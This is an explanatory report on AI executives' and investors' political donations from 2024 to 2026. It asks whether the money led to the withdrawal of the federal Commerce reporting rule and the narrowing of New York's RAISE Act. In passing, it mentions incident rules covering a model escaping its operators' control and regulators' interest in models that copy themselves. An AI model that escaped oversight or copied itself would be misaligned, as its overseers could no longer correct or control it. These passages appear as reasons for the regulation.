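# Political donations, the revolving door and the weakening of AI transparency rules

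## The question, the rules at stake and the donation record

Between 2024 and 2026, American officials made their first decisions about what companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must disclose about them. Some disclosure rules became law, others became law in a narrower form than their authors wanted, and at least one remained a proposal. In those years, executives of and investors in these companies became some of the largest political donors in the country. Many observers link the donations to what happened to the rules. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election-money laws, wrote in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's early money for the Trump administration had generated clear "returns" in influence over policy.

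Whether the evidence supports such a claim depends on its wording. One testable version is that officials weaken transparency rules more often when the affected firms or their executives have donated to them.

A transparency rule here is a law, regulation or order that makes AI developers give the government or the public information about their models, tests or incidents. Officials weaken a rule when they withdraw, block, delay or narrow it compared with an earlier published version. The claim is that officials are more likely to weaken a rule if they have received a gift from a firm the rule would bind, or from its executives. Checking this requires counting the rules weakened and the rules left intact, both with and without a prior gift. Journalists mostly report the cases where a rule was weakened after a gift, because a gift followed by no favour usually isn't news.

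A donation *predicts* weaker rules if knowing about it improves a guess about what the official will do, and *causes* them if the official would have decided differently without it. A donation can predict weaker rules without causing them, because donors like to support politicians who already agree with them. A president who campaigned against AI regulation, for example, would probably have cut it with or without an investor's money. A real effect can also be hidden if firms give mainly to officials who threaten them. If the money softens those officials only partway, they may still end up stricter than the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with similar firms, officials or decisions without the donation, because the order of dates alone is not enough.

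### What transparency rules require

Most of these rules cover one or more of three kinds of information. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Test results describe what evaluators tried and how the model performed. Incident reports are notices that a developer must send within a fixed time after something goes wrong, such as when someone steals a copy of a model or a model escapes its operators' control.

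A duty to report requires the developer to send information to an agency, which may keep it confidential, while a duty to publish lets anyone read it, including journalists, rival companies and people looking for weak points. Confidential reports can therefore go into more detail about security, but outsiders cannot check them and must trust the agency to act on what it learns. An official could replace a duty to publish with a duty to report and describe the result as the same rule, but the change would count as narrowing under the definition above.

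### How officials make and unmake rules

A federal agency normally makes a regulation in two steps. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, often for 30 or 60 days. It then revises the text and publishes a final rule, which binds companies from a stated date. Before publishing the final rule, the agency can withdraw the proposal or leave it unfinished without a vote. Dropping a final rule is harder, because the agency must usually repeat both steps and give reasons that a court can review. The reporting rule, which would have required large AI developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter, was still a proposal when the Trump administration took office.

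An executive order needs only the president's signature, with no comment period, and a later president can revoke it on the first day in office. The president issues one to tell agencies how to use powers they already have under the Constitution or an act of Congress. An order normally cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a statute allows it. State rules go through a legislature and then a governor, who can sign, veto, or bargain for changes.

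The "deciding official" depends on the type of rule. For an executive order, it is the president. For a federal regulation, it is an agency head whom the president appointed and can usually dismiss, and for a state law, it is the legislators and the governor. Donations to a pro-Trump group are relevant to federal decisions but hardly at all to a governor's. The definition of weakening also excludes cases where staff soften a rule before a draft is published, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

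### The routes money takes, and the records of each

**Candidate donations** are the most visible route and, at the federal level, the smallest. Federal law limits what one person may give a candidate, to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and bars corporations from giving to candidates. Candidates report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), usually every quarter, the name and employer of each donor who gives more than $200. These reports don't show who asked for the donation or what the donor and candidate discussed. The largest gift that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in 2025 was $7,000 to a fundraising committee for the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. State limits vary, and some states have none, so a gift to a governor or a state attorney general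 can be much larger.

**Super PACs** are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They exist because of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* and related rulings. The courts reasoned that money a candidate never controls cannot corrupt the candidate, as the Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025) explains. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubts this reasoning.

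MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, seems to have little separation from him. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes Trump saying of its funds, "This is my money that I control," and notes that the law forbids such control. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the group has also held dinners at $1 million or more a plate that Trump attended. A donor at such a dinner gets access, meaning the chance to put a case to an official in person, by telephone or through senior staff. It is therefore reasonable, when asking whether gifts predict decisions, to treat a gift to MAGA Inc. as a gift to the president, whatever its legal form.

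Super PACs name their donors to the FEC, but often late. In a year without a federal general election, they can file just twice, by 31 July and 31 January. The investor Marc Andreessen gave MAGA Inc. $500,000 on 3 February 2025, and the group disclosed it 178 days later, on 31 July, in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025). In election years, super PACs file quarterly or monthly, as well as just before and after the vote, and they must report large spending for or against a candidate within a day or two. MAGA Inc. lists its gifts as "other federal receipts", so the line for contributions shows zero. A super PAC may also receive money from a group that does not disclose its donors. Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit, passed more than $21 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026).

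**Inaugural funds** pay for presidential inauguration festivities. Federal law does not limit the size of gifts to them and allows corporations to give. The fund must file a list of donors with the FEC within 90 days of the inauguration, but it does not have to disclose its spending, so outsiders cannot tell what a particular gift paid for. The Brennan Center found that Trump's second inaugural fund raised $245 million. The public learned of Altman's gift before the fund filed its list only because OpenAI confirmed the plan to reporters in December 2024 (Associated Press, *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’*, 2024).

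**Nonprofits** organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may campaign on issues and, within limits, on elections without naming their donors. Their annual tax returns can arrive more than ten months after the year ends, and the public copies show totals and grants but not donors' names. This is the least transparent of the routes, and both sides of the AI debate use it. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light, nationally uniform AI regulation, has an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, is itself a nonprofit with several super PACs attached. CNBC reported in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although its head, Brad Carson, said that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Outsiders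 know about the gifts from its largest known donor, Anthropic, because Anthropic (2026) announced them.

**Lobbying** is paying people to argue a company's case to officials. Firms report it to Congress within about 20 days of the end of each quarter, sooner than any other regular disclosure. The reports list the amount spent, the bills and issues, and the chambers or agencies contacted, but not which officials the lobbyists met or what they asked for. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

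The public learns of a donation months after it arrives, but the official or the official's staff may know of it the same day. Any attempt to judge whether a donation influenced a policy decision therefore has to use the date it was received, not the date it was disclosed. The delay also means that voters who object to a decision often cannot yet know who had given money to whom.

### The main gifts, 2024 to 2026

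Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August to December 2025, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) covers the same committee to the end of March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) describes a personal donation to the safeguards side by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which FEC filings revealed in July 2026.

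| Date of gift | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2024 | Elon Musk (xAI, SpaceX, Tesla) | Republican candidates and groups | over $290 million | Brennan Center |
| December 2024 (announced) | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Trump inaugural fund | $1 million | Associated Press |
| 3 February 2025 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | MAGA Inc. | $500,000 | MAGA Inc. |
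| 31 March 2025 | Marc Andreessen | MAGA Inc. | $2.5 million | MAGA Inc. |
| By 30 June 2025 | Tools for Humanity (co-founded by Altman) | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Brennan Center |
| 27 June 2025 | Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Brennan Center |
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Leading the Future |
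| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Brennan Center |
| January–March 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Transformer |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Public First (super PAC) | $1 million | Washington Examiner |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic |

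The gifts to MAGA Inc. in this table total $38 million, about as much as the three companies spent on lobbying over nearly three years. MAGA Inc. raised $176.9 million in the first half of 2025 and more than $289 million in the whole year, the second figure coming from NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. The listed AI money was about 13% of the year's receipts. Most of it came from the Brockmans, whose $25 million was nearly a quarter of what the group raised in the second half of the year, as Schouten calculated for CNN in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Only the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com had given more since the 2024 election, with $30 million. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive together gave as much as the Brockmans.

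MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304.4 million in cash, raised another $170.3 million by 23 November and had $3.5 million left that day, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). That puts its receipts over the two years at roughly $460 million. In 2025, 96% of the money came from people and companies that gave $1 million or more. AI donors were prominent among them, but the group did not depend on them, since it would still have had about seven-eighths of its 2025 income without the AI donors in the table.

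Some of these donors fit the question better than others, because transparency rules bind the developers of advanced models. Musk controls one such developer, but he also sells rockets, cars and satellite links, and he was at odds with Trump when he donated. According to the Brennan Center, he gave shortly after expressing regret over their public feud and was attacking Trump's budget bill again within days. It would be a stretch to read his $5 million as a payment for AI policy. A rule for frontier developers would not normally cover Tools for Humanity, which is best known for a device that scans people's eyes to prove that they are human. Andreessen and Horowitz are investors, so such a rule would affect them only through the companies they own shares in. On a strict reading, the Brockman gift to MAGA Inc. is the clearest case of an affected firm's executive giving a large sum to a group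 tied to the official in charge.

Leading the Future spends money for and against candidates for Congress, mostly through two other super PACs, rather than giving it to the officials who decide the rules. Any influence it has on sitting legislators comes from their hope of its support or fear of its opposition. It is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. By the end of March 2026, the Leading the Future super PAC had raised $75.5 million, of which $75 million came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans.

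The network announced a total of $125 million for the second half of 2025, which NOTUS reported as the combined figure for its super PACs and nonprofits. The main super PAC's filing for those months shows $50.3 million. Money in the affiliated groups may explain much of the difference and pledges some of it, but the filing doesn't show how much each accounts for.

On the other side, Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so around $60 million came from other sources, most of them unnamed. Anthropic attached a condition to both of its gifts: the group may use them for public education and policy work but not to influence any candidate's election. Amodei's personal gift of $1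 million has no such condition. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a group whose policy work is already funded can raise other money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from FEC records that the two networks together had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries.

Anthropic said that it gave its first donation partly to help "demand transparency from the companies building the most powerful AI models". A simple count of AI companies that had given money would group this donation with gifts from people who want fewer rules. The sensible test, for donors on both sides, is whether officials move in the direction the donor wanted. But donors' wishes are not always obvious. CNBC found that both networks accept some regulation and differ most over preemption, which is federal action that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws.

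### How Brockman and OpenAI explain the gifts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had almost no history as a donor before September 2025. His largest federal gift until then was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, NOTUS found in FEC records. In a social media post on New Year's Eve 2025, he wrote that he and his wife had begun "getting involved politically" because they believed the country "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that AI develops responsibly at home and America stays competitive. Altman had explained his own inaugural gift in similar terms a year earlier, saying that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI". Neither man mentioned disclosure rules. Their statements do little to show whether they hoped for a particular policy or admired the president's general approach.

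Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, recounts that OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and that Brockman told staff in June 2026 that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more.

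In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI stated that the Brockmans made the gifts "in a personal capacity", that the company does not direct Leading the Future or see into its operations, and that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. Nothing in the filings contradicts the last point, and the cheques to Leading the Future came from the Brockmans.

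The claim of distance is harder to accept in full. Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, told a reporter in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say" through the network's two leaders. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which published the messages, also reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the network. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders make all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start and has no current role. Leamer may have been loosely counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's, but if someone on the network's payroll did so, a member of Congress could easily do the same.

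The dispute matters less for prediction than for judging motive and whether the company should be held responsible for the donation. The question covers executives as well as firms, and an official who wanted to please OpenAI, or feared crossing it, would be unlikely to ignore a gift from its president. Leading the Future's FEC filing lists Brockman's employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder.

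### The complaint about hidden payments

Super PACs must also disclose their spending. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint with the FEC accusing American Mission and Think Big, the super PACs through which Leading the Future does most of its campaigning, of breaking the disclosure rules. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of their spending went to newly formed companies registered in Delaware with no public presence, which concealed who finally received the money. Birnbaum (2026) reported the allegation for Bloomberg in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, along with the groups' reply that they had complied with the law. By then the two had spent over $13 million on primaries. By late October Leading the Future's network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised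 in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

If the allegation is right, the public can see that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans donated to the super PACs, and which candidates the super PACs supported or opposed, but not which consultants, advertisers or other firms earned the money. This doesn't change any figure in the table, but it makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shared vendors with a campaign, which is a common way to find out whether its spending was independent.

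## The federal reporting rule withdrawn in 2025

The main allegation that AI money bought a weaker federal transparency rule concerns the reporting rule. The Commerce Department proposed it in September 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew it at the end of 2025. Between those dates, MAGA Inc. received around $40 million from AI executives, investors and a company linked to one of them.

### What companies would have had to report

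The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments for 30 days. The rule would have applied to any US company, organisation or individual that carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication), or planned to do so within six months. It would also have applied to anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a large computing cluster, meaning machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and theoretically able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

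These limits roughly match. A cluster right at the threshold would need about eleven and a half days to complete 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical top speed, and perhaps a month at the speeds that real training runs reach. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits in 2024, all well-resourced technology companies. BIS said the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed, so it was writing the rule mainly for the next generation of models.

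On the 15th of January, April, July and October each year, a covered company would have emailed BIS a notice of any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions. The company would then have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that stopped this work would still have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

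BIS's questions had to cover the company's current and planned training, who owned and held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protected its training and weights against attack. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done to meet its safety goals. BIS was especially interested in whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

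That list was a minimum, because the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, as Bullock (2024) noted in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. BIS could therefore have asked about new dangers without writing a new rule. Companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when. BIS would have made those choices under the rule, and a company that refused could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

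The answers would have gone to the government and stayed confidential, because the law behind the rule forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The rule's withdrawal counts as weakening a transparency rule, but the government bore the direct loss. The public would have benefited only if officials had acted on what they learned.

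### The order and the statute behind the rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require these reports. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence, for the power to bind companies. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS had already used this authority on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing such models. The rule would have made that one-time survey a regular requirement.

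The rule was legally novel because its reporting requirement was permanent. Governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of single industries, including, Bullock found, a 1994 study of artificial intelligence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected in its comment that the act is an emergency law and that Commerce should not use it in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Several Republican politicians had made much the same objection to the order itself. Bullock thought the critics' policy argument was fair but their legal argument was weak, because the act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. He did not expect a lawsuit. The companies bound by the rule were the most likely to be able to sue, and none seemed to want to.

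When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he cancelled the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. His Commerce Department could still have rewritten the proposal to rely on the act and finished it. Revoking the order and not finishing the rule were therefore separate decisions, and political donations could have influenced one without influencing the other.

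### What companies asked for

In the public comments of October 2024, AI companies and their trade groups asked for a lighter rule, although they could have asked for its withdrawal.

According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI went further, asking that BIS collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and use it solely to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That phrase comes from Biden's order, but limiting BIS to that purpose would presumably have stopped it from using the answers to prepare other kinds of regulation. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, nor did any rival that commented.

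The trade groups focused on reporting frequency, workload and confidentiality. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It also asked that companies with nothing new to report be allowed to confirm that instead of filing a detailed report. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), made similar requests and wanted BIS to drop questions that were not critical to national security. It also asked for room to explain answers, for instance where a questionnaire treated a "pause" in development as the main safety measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports, more guidance and the same freedom-of-information exemption.

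All three groups said BIS had underestimated the work. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a company would need fewer than two full-time employees to comply. That cost is trivial for a firm that can afford a training run of this size, and it is unlikely that anyone would give $25 million to avoid it. A firm might have worried more about BIS's freedom to ask anything it liked, or about the reports leading to licensing.

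Commenters outside the industry were more divided than those within it. ITIF, a think tank generally friendly to technology companies, accepted in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have made the rule harder for a later president to drop. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked for broader reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips.

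OpenAI and the trade groups asked for a narrower rule and some clarification, but the rule was withdrawn altogether. The donors may not have needed this outcome, and their gifts may have had other purposes. But the comments may also understate what companies wanted. The Biden administration had already decided to require reports, so asking it to drop the rule would have been pointless. A company could also say something different in a private meeting or to the next administration. The comments do rule out the possibility that the whole industry openly fought mandatory reporting and then paid to end it.

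### What The Lever alleged

*AI Regulation Was Coming. Then Trump Killed It*, an investigation by Freddy Brewster published by the news outlet The Lever in September 2026, examined the donations alongside the rule. Brewster drew on the published proposal, Federal Election Commission filings, documents showing how companies had responded to the rule, and the federal regulatory agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned and finished rules. The Lever summarized its findings as "money in, regulations out", according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

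Brewster alleged that the rule died "amid a flood of tech industry campaign cash" to Trump's political operation, and that the same AI companies waged a "pressure campaign" against it before presenting themselves as supporters of federal regulation. Raw Story highlighted that the withdrawal came less than three months after Greg Brockman and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million. Rashid (2026), in *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, a summary for The New Republic, also wrote that OpenAI balked at the rule. Rashid's account includes no reply from the White House, the Commerce Department or the donors. OpenAI had said in June, before the investigation appeared, that the Brockmans gave as private individuals.

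The charge of a pressure campaign fits poorly with the comments that OpenAI and the trade groups filed, unless the pressure took place elsewhere. Brewster wrote that officials thought the rule necessary to prevent "dangerous accidents" that could cost lives. The quoted passage in the Federal Register is about products that contain AI models, especially in defence work, and BIS argued that the military needed to know which models it could rely on. BIS also worried about misuse by hostile states and terrorists, but it justified the rule mainly as a way to keep the defence industry well supplied and secure.

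### The dates and the sums

The table lists the main decisions alongside the gifts to MAGA Inc. that The Lever reported, with exact dates from the group's filings where known.

| Date | Decision or statement | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | |
| 2 December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel it | |
| July 2024 | Republican platform repeats the promise | |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes the reporting rule | |
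| January 2025, before the inauguration | | Tools for Humanity, $5 million |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a follow-up order on AI | |
| February 2025 | | Andreessen and Horowitz, $500,000 each |
| March 2025 | | Andreessen and Horowitz, $5 million together |
| 27 June 2025 | | Musk, $5 million |
| September 2025 | | Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
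| December 2025 | Withdrawal appears in the autumn regulatory agenda | |

Rashid wrote that Trump signed an order ending Biden's AI policies "only nine days" after the gift from Tools for Humanity. This could mean the revocation on 20 January or the follow-up order on 23 January, which would date the gift to 11 or 14 January. Both dates fit Raw Story's report that the gift was made in January 2025, and both fall before the revocation. The short interval proves little, because Trump could not sign orders until he took office at noon on 20 January, and he had promised to cancel Biden's order on his first day. Any gift made in the run-up to the inauguration would have come shortly before the revocation, whatever the reason for it.

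The headline's $50 million is harder to reproduce. The gifts Raw Story listed total $44 million: $5 million from Tools for Humanity, $9 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $5 million from Musk and $25 million from the Brockmans. Rashid reported only $6 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, which would make the total $41 million. Rashid's figure fits MAGA Inc.'s filing better. The filing shows $3 million from Andreessen by the end of March, and Rashid reported that Horowitz matched the first gift and shared in the next. The $9 million may include later gifts, because the election records Raw Story linked to cover the whole 2025–26 cycle. Brewster also mentioned inaugural donations, and Altman's $1 million plus similar sums from other technology companies could account for the rest of the $50 million.

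The timing of the gifts matters more than their total. Only $5 million of the $41 million, from Tools for Humanity, had arrived by the time Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The other $36 million came between the revocation and the withdrawal of the rule. Setting the total against "the death of the rule" therefore combines two separate claims, one about why Trump revoked the order and another about why his administration never brought the rule back.

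### Did money cause the revocation?

Trump promised to cancel Order 14110 before any of the gifts in The Lever's timeline, which begin in 2024 according to Raw Story. About a month after Biden signed the order, Trump said at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it "on day one", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He presented this as a defence of free speech and, in the same sentence, promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. He did not mention reports to the Commerce Department, and BIS did not propose the rule until nine months later.

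The Republican Party platform adopted in July 2024 repeated the promise but gave a different reason, calling the order a hindrance to innovation. This was closer to the technology investors' own complaint. Trump had begun raising money from them by then. The investor David Sacks, who later became his AI adviser, hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June. Donors may have influenced how Republicans justified the promise, but their donations can't have caused it, because the promise came first.

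Donations probably did little to persuade Trump to keep a promise he might otherwise have dropped. He revoked the order within hours of taking office, in a document that rescinded dozens of Biden's other orders on subjects from immigration to climate. Most of these had nothing to do with AI donors. He appears to have been clearing away his predecessor's whole programme, and it would have been surprising if he had kept an order he had attacked by name.

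Money may instead have mattered by helping Trump win. AI investors gave millions to his 2024 campaign, as Rashid noted, and Musk spent far more on the election. If that money helped him win, it helped bring about everything he did on his first day. But the donors would then have helped elect a candidate whose position was already public, without necessarily changing what he intended to do. The Tools for Humanity gift came after the election, so it could not have helped him win.

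AI donations therefore probably did not cause the revocation. Knowing about them would not have improved a forecast either, because the Cedar Rapids speech and the election result were enough to predict it.

### Did later money keep the rule from returning?

The dates fit the second claim better. The rule stayed on the regulatory agenda as an active proposal for almost eleven months after Trump revoked the order behind it. During that time, MAGA Inc. received $36 million from AI donors, including Brockman, who was president of a company that the rule would almost certainly have covered. An official with doubts about dropping the rule would have had good reason to think that the president's supporters wanted it dropped.

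But the administration had set its direction on AI before most of that money arrived. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 told officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. A proposal to make AI companies report to the government every quarter was an obvious target, and BIS could stop working on it without any further decision. The entry in the autumn agenda may have done little more than officially record that the rule had been abandoned in January, eight months before the Brockmans' gift.

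The claim would be much stronger with evidence that officials seriously considered finishing the rule in 2025, such as a revised draft, a meeting about it, or a record of someone at Commerce who argued for it and lost after a donor intervened. In the accounts by Raw Story and Rashid, the case against the later donors rests on the order of events and the size of the gifts. It would help to compare this rule with other unfinished Biden-era proposals that Trump's party disliked and no large donor cared about. This withdrawal would look more suspicious if the administration let many of those proposals go ahead. If it withdrew them just as often and as quickly, the AI money had no visible effect.

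Another possibility is that the donors had accepted that the rule was finished and made the later gifts to prevent a similar one. This is difficult to test over a few months, because the outcome would look the same if the president had no interest in regulation anyway, but the events of 2026 provide a partial test.

Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* reported that by May 2026 the administration was considering safety evaluations and reports on risky models, many of them similar to the Biden-era measures that Trump had undone. The article attributed the change mostly to new models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit security flaws. It also noted that Sacks, who had championed deregulation, left in late March, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken over his role and were more concerned with security. If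 the 2025 gifts were meant to protect the donors from such measures, they did not do so for long. The change came about 14 months after the March gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz and about eight months after the Brockmans' gift. Mythos and the change of advisers seem to have affected policy more than the $36 million in donations did.

Even so, the old rule did not return. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described what had emerged by June as interventions in particular companies, voluntary frameworks and executive actions, with few published standards. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) recounted that some executives who had backed deregulation came to regret the result, telling Politico that this ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Under the reporting rule, companies would at least have known what they had to send, when, and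 who could see it.

In September 2026, as technology leaders warned about AI and support for new safeguards grew, Trump dismissed the idea, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He had resisted formal rules before the donors gave him money, and he kept resisting them after prominent people in the industry changed their minds, so he probably would have let this rule lapse without the donations. But the industry was divided, and he may have been listening to those of his largest donors who still opposed regulation.

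## New York's RAISE Act: the bill passed and the law signed

New York revised its AI bill, so the final text can be compared with what companies had asked for, unlike the federal reporting rule, which the Commerce Department dropped entirely. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text, after people on both sides of the debate had raised money for her re-election. The negotiated law falls between the two versions.

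### How a governor reopens a passed bill

A New York governor cannot change a bill on her own, but she can negotiate changes after the legislature has voted. She can put off her decision until the end of the calendar year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* explains that once the legislature formally delivers the bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. Her staff send the sponsors a marked-up text, called a redline, and the sponsors know that she may veto the bill if they reject her changes. If the two sides agree, she signs the bill as it passed, and lawmakers promise to pass the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes the practice as an alternative to a veto.

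Hochul's staff sent the RAISE redline on 9 December 2025. She signed the original text on 19 December, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that she approved it on the condition that the amendments pass. The Assembly passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, so it may formally have been in force for eight days.

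This bargaining happens in private. Hochul's office did not release the redline, and outsiders know about it only from people who read it and from Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), whose reporter viewed the proposed changes.

### The three texts

The table's information on the June bill comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Its information on the final law comes from the amendment published by the New York State Senate. Its information on the rewrite comes from two articles by journalists whose sources had read the rewrite, one by Issie Lapowsky for Transformer (2025) and one in The American Prospect. SB 53 is the California transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

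| Subject | Bill passed, June 2025 | Hochul's rewrite, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Changed to California's test |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm; put safeguards in place | Publish a framework describing a general approach | Publish and follow a framework describing "in detail" how the company handles each risk | Weakened, but stricter than California |
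| Test results | Keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish results | Publish summaries with each new model | Record-keeping removed, publication added |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | Removed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours after learning of one or having good reason to suspect one | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, on the same terms; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Survived; stricter than California |
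| Incidents covered | Theft or escape of a model, failed controls and similar events that show increased risk | Mostly events that have already done harm | Mostly events that have already done harm | Narrowed |
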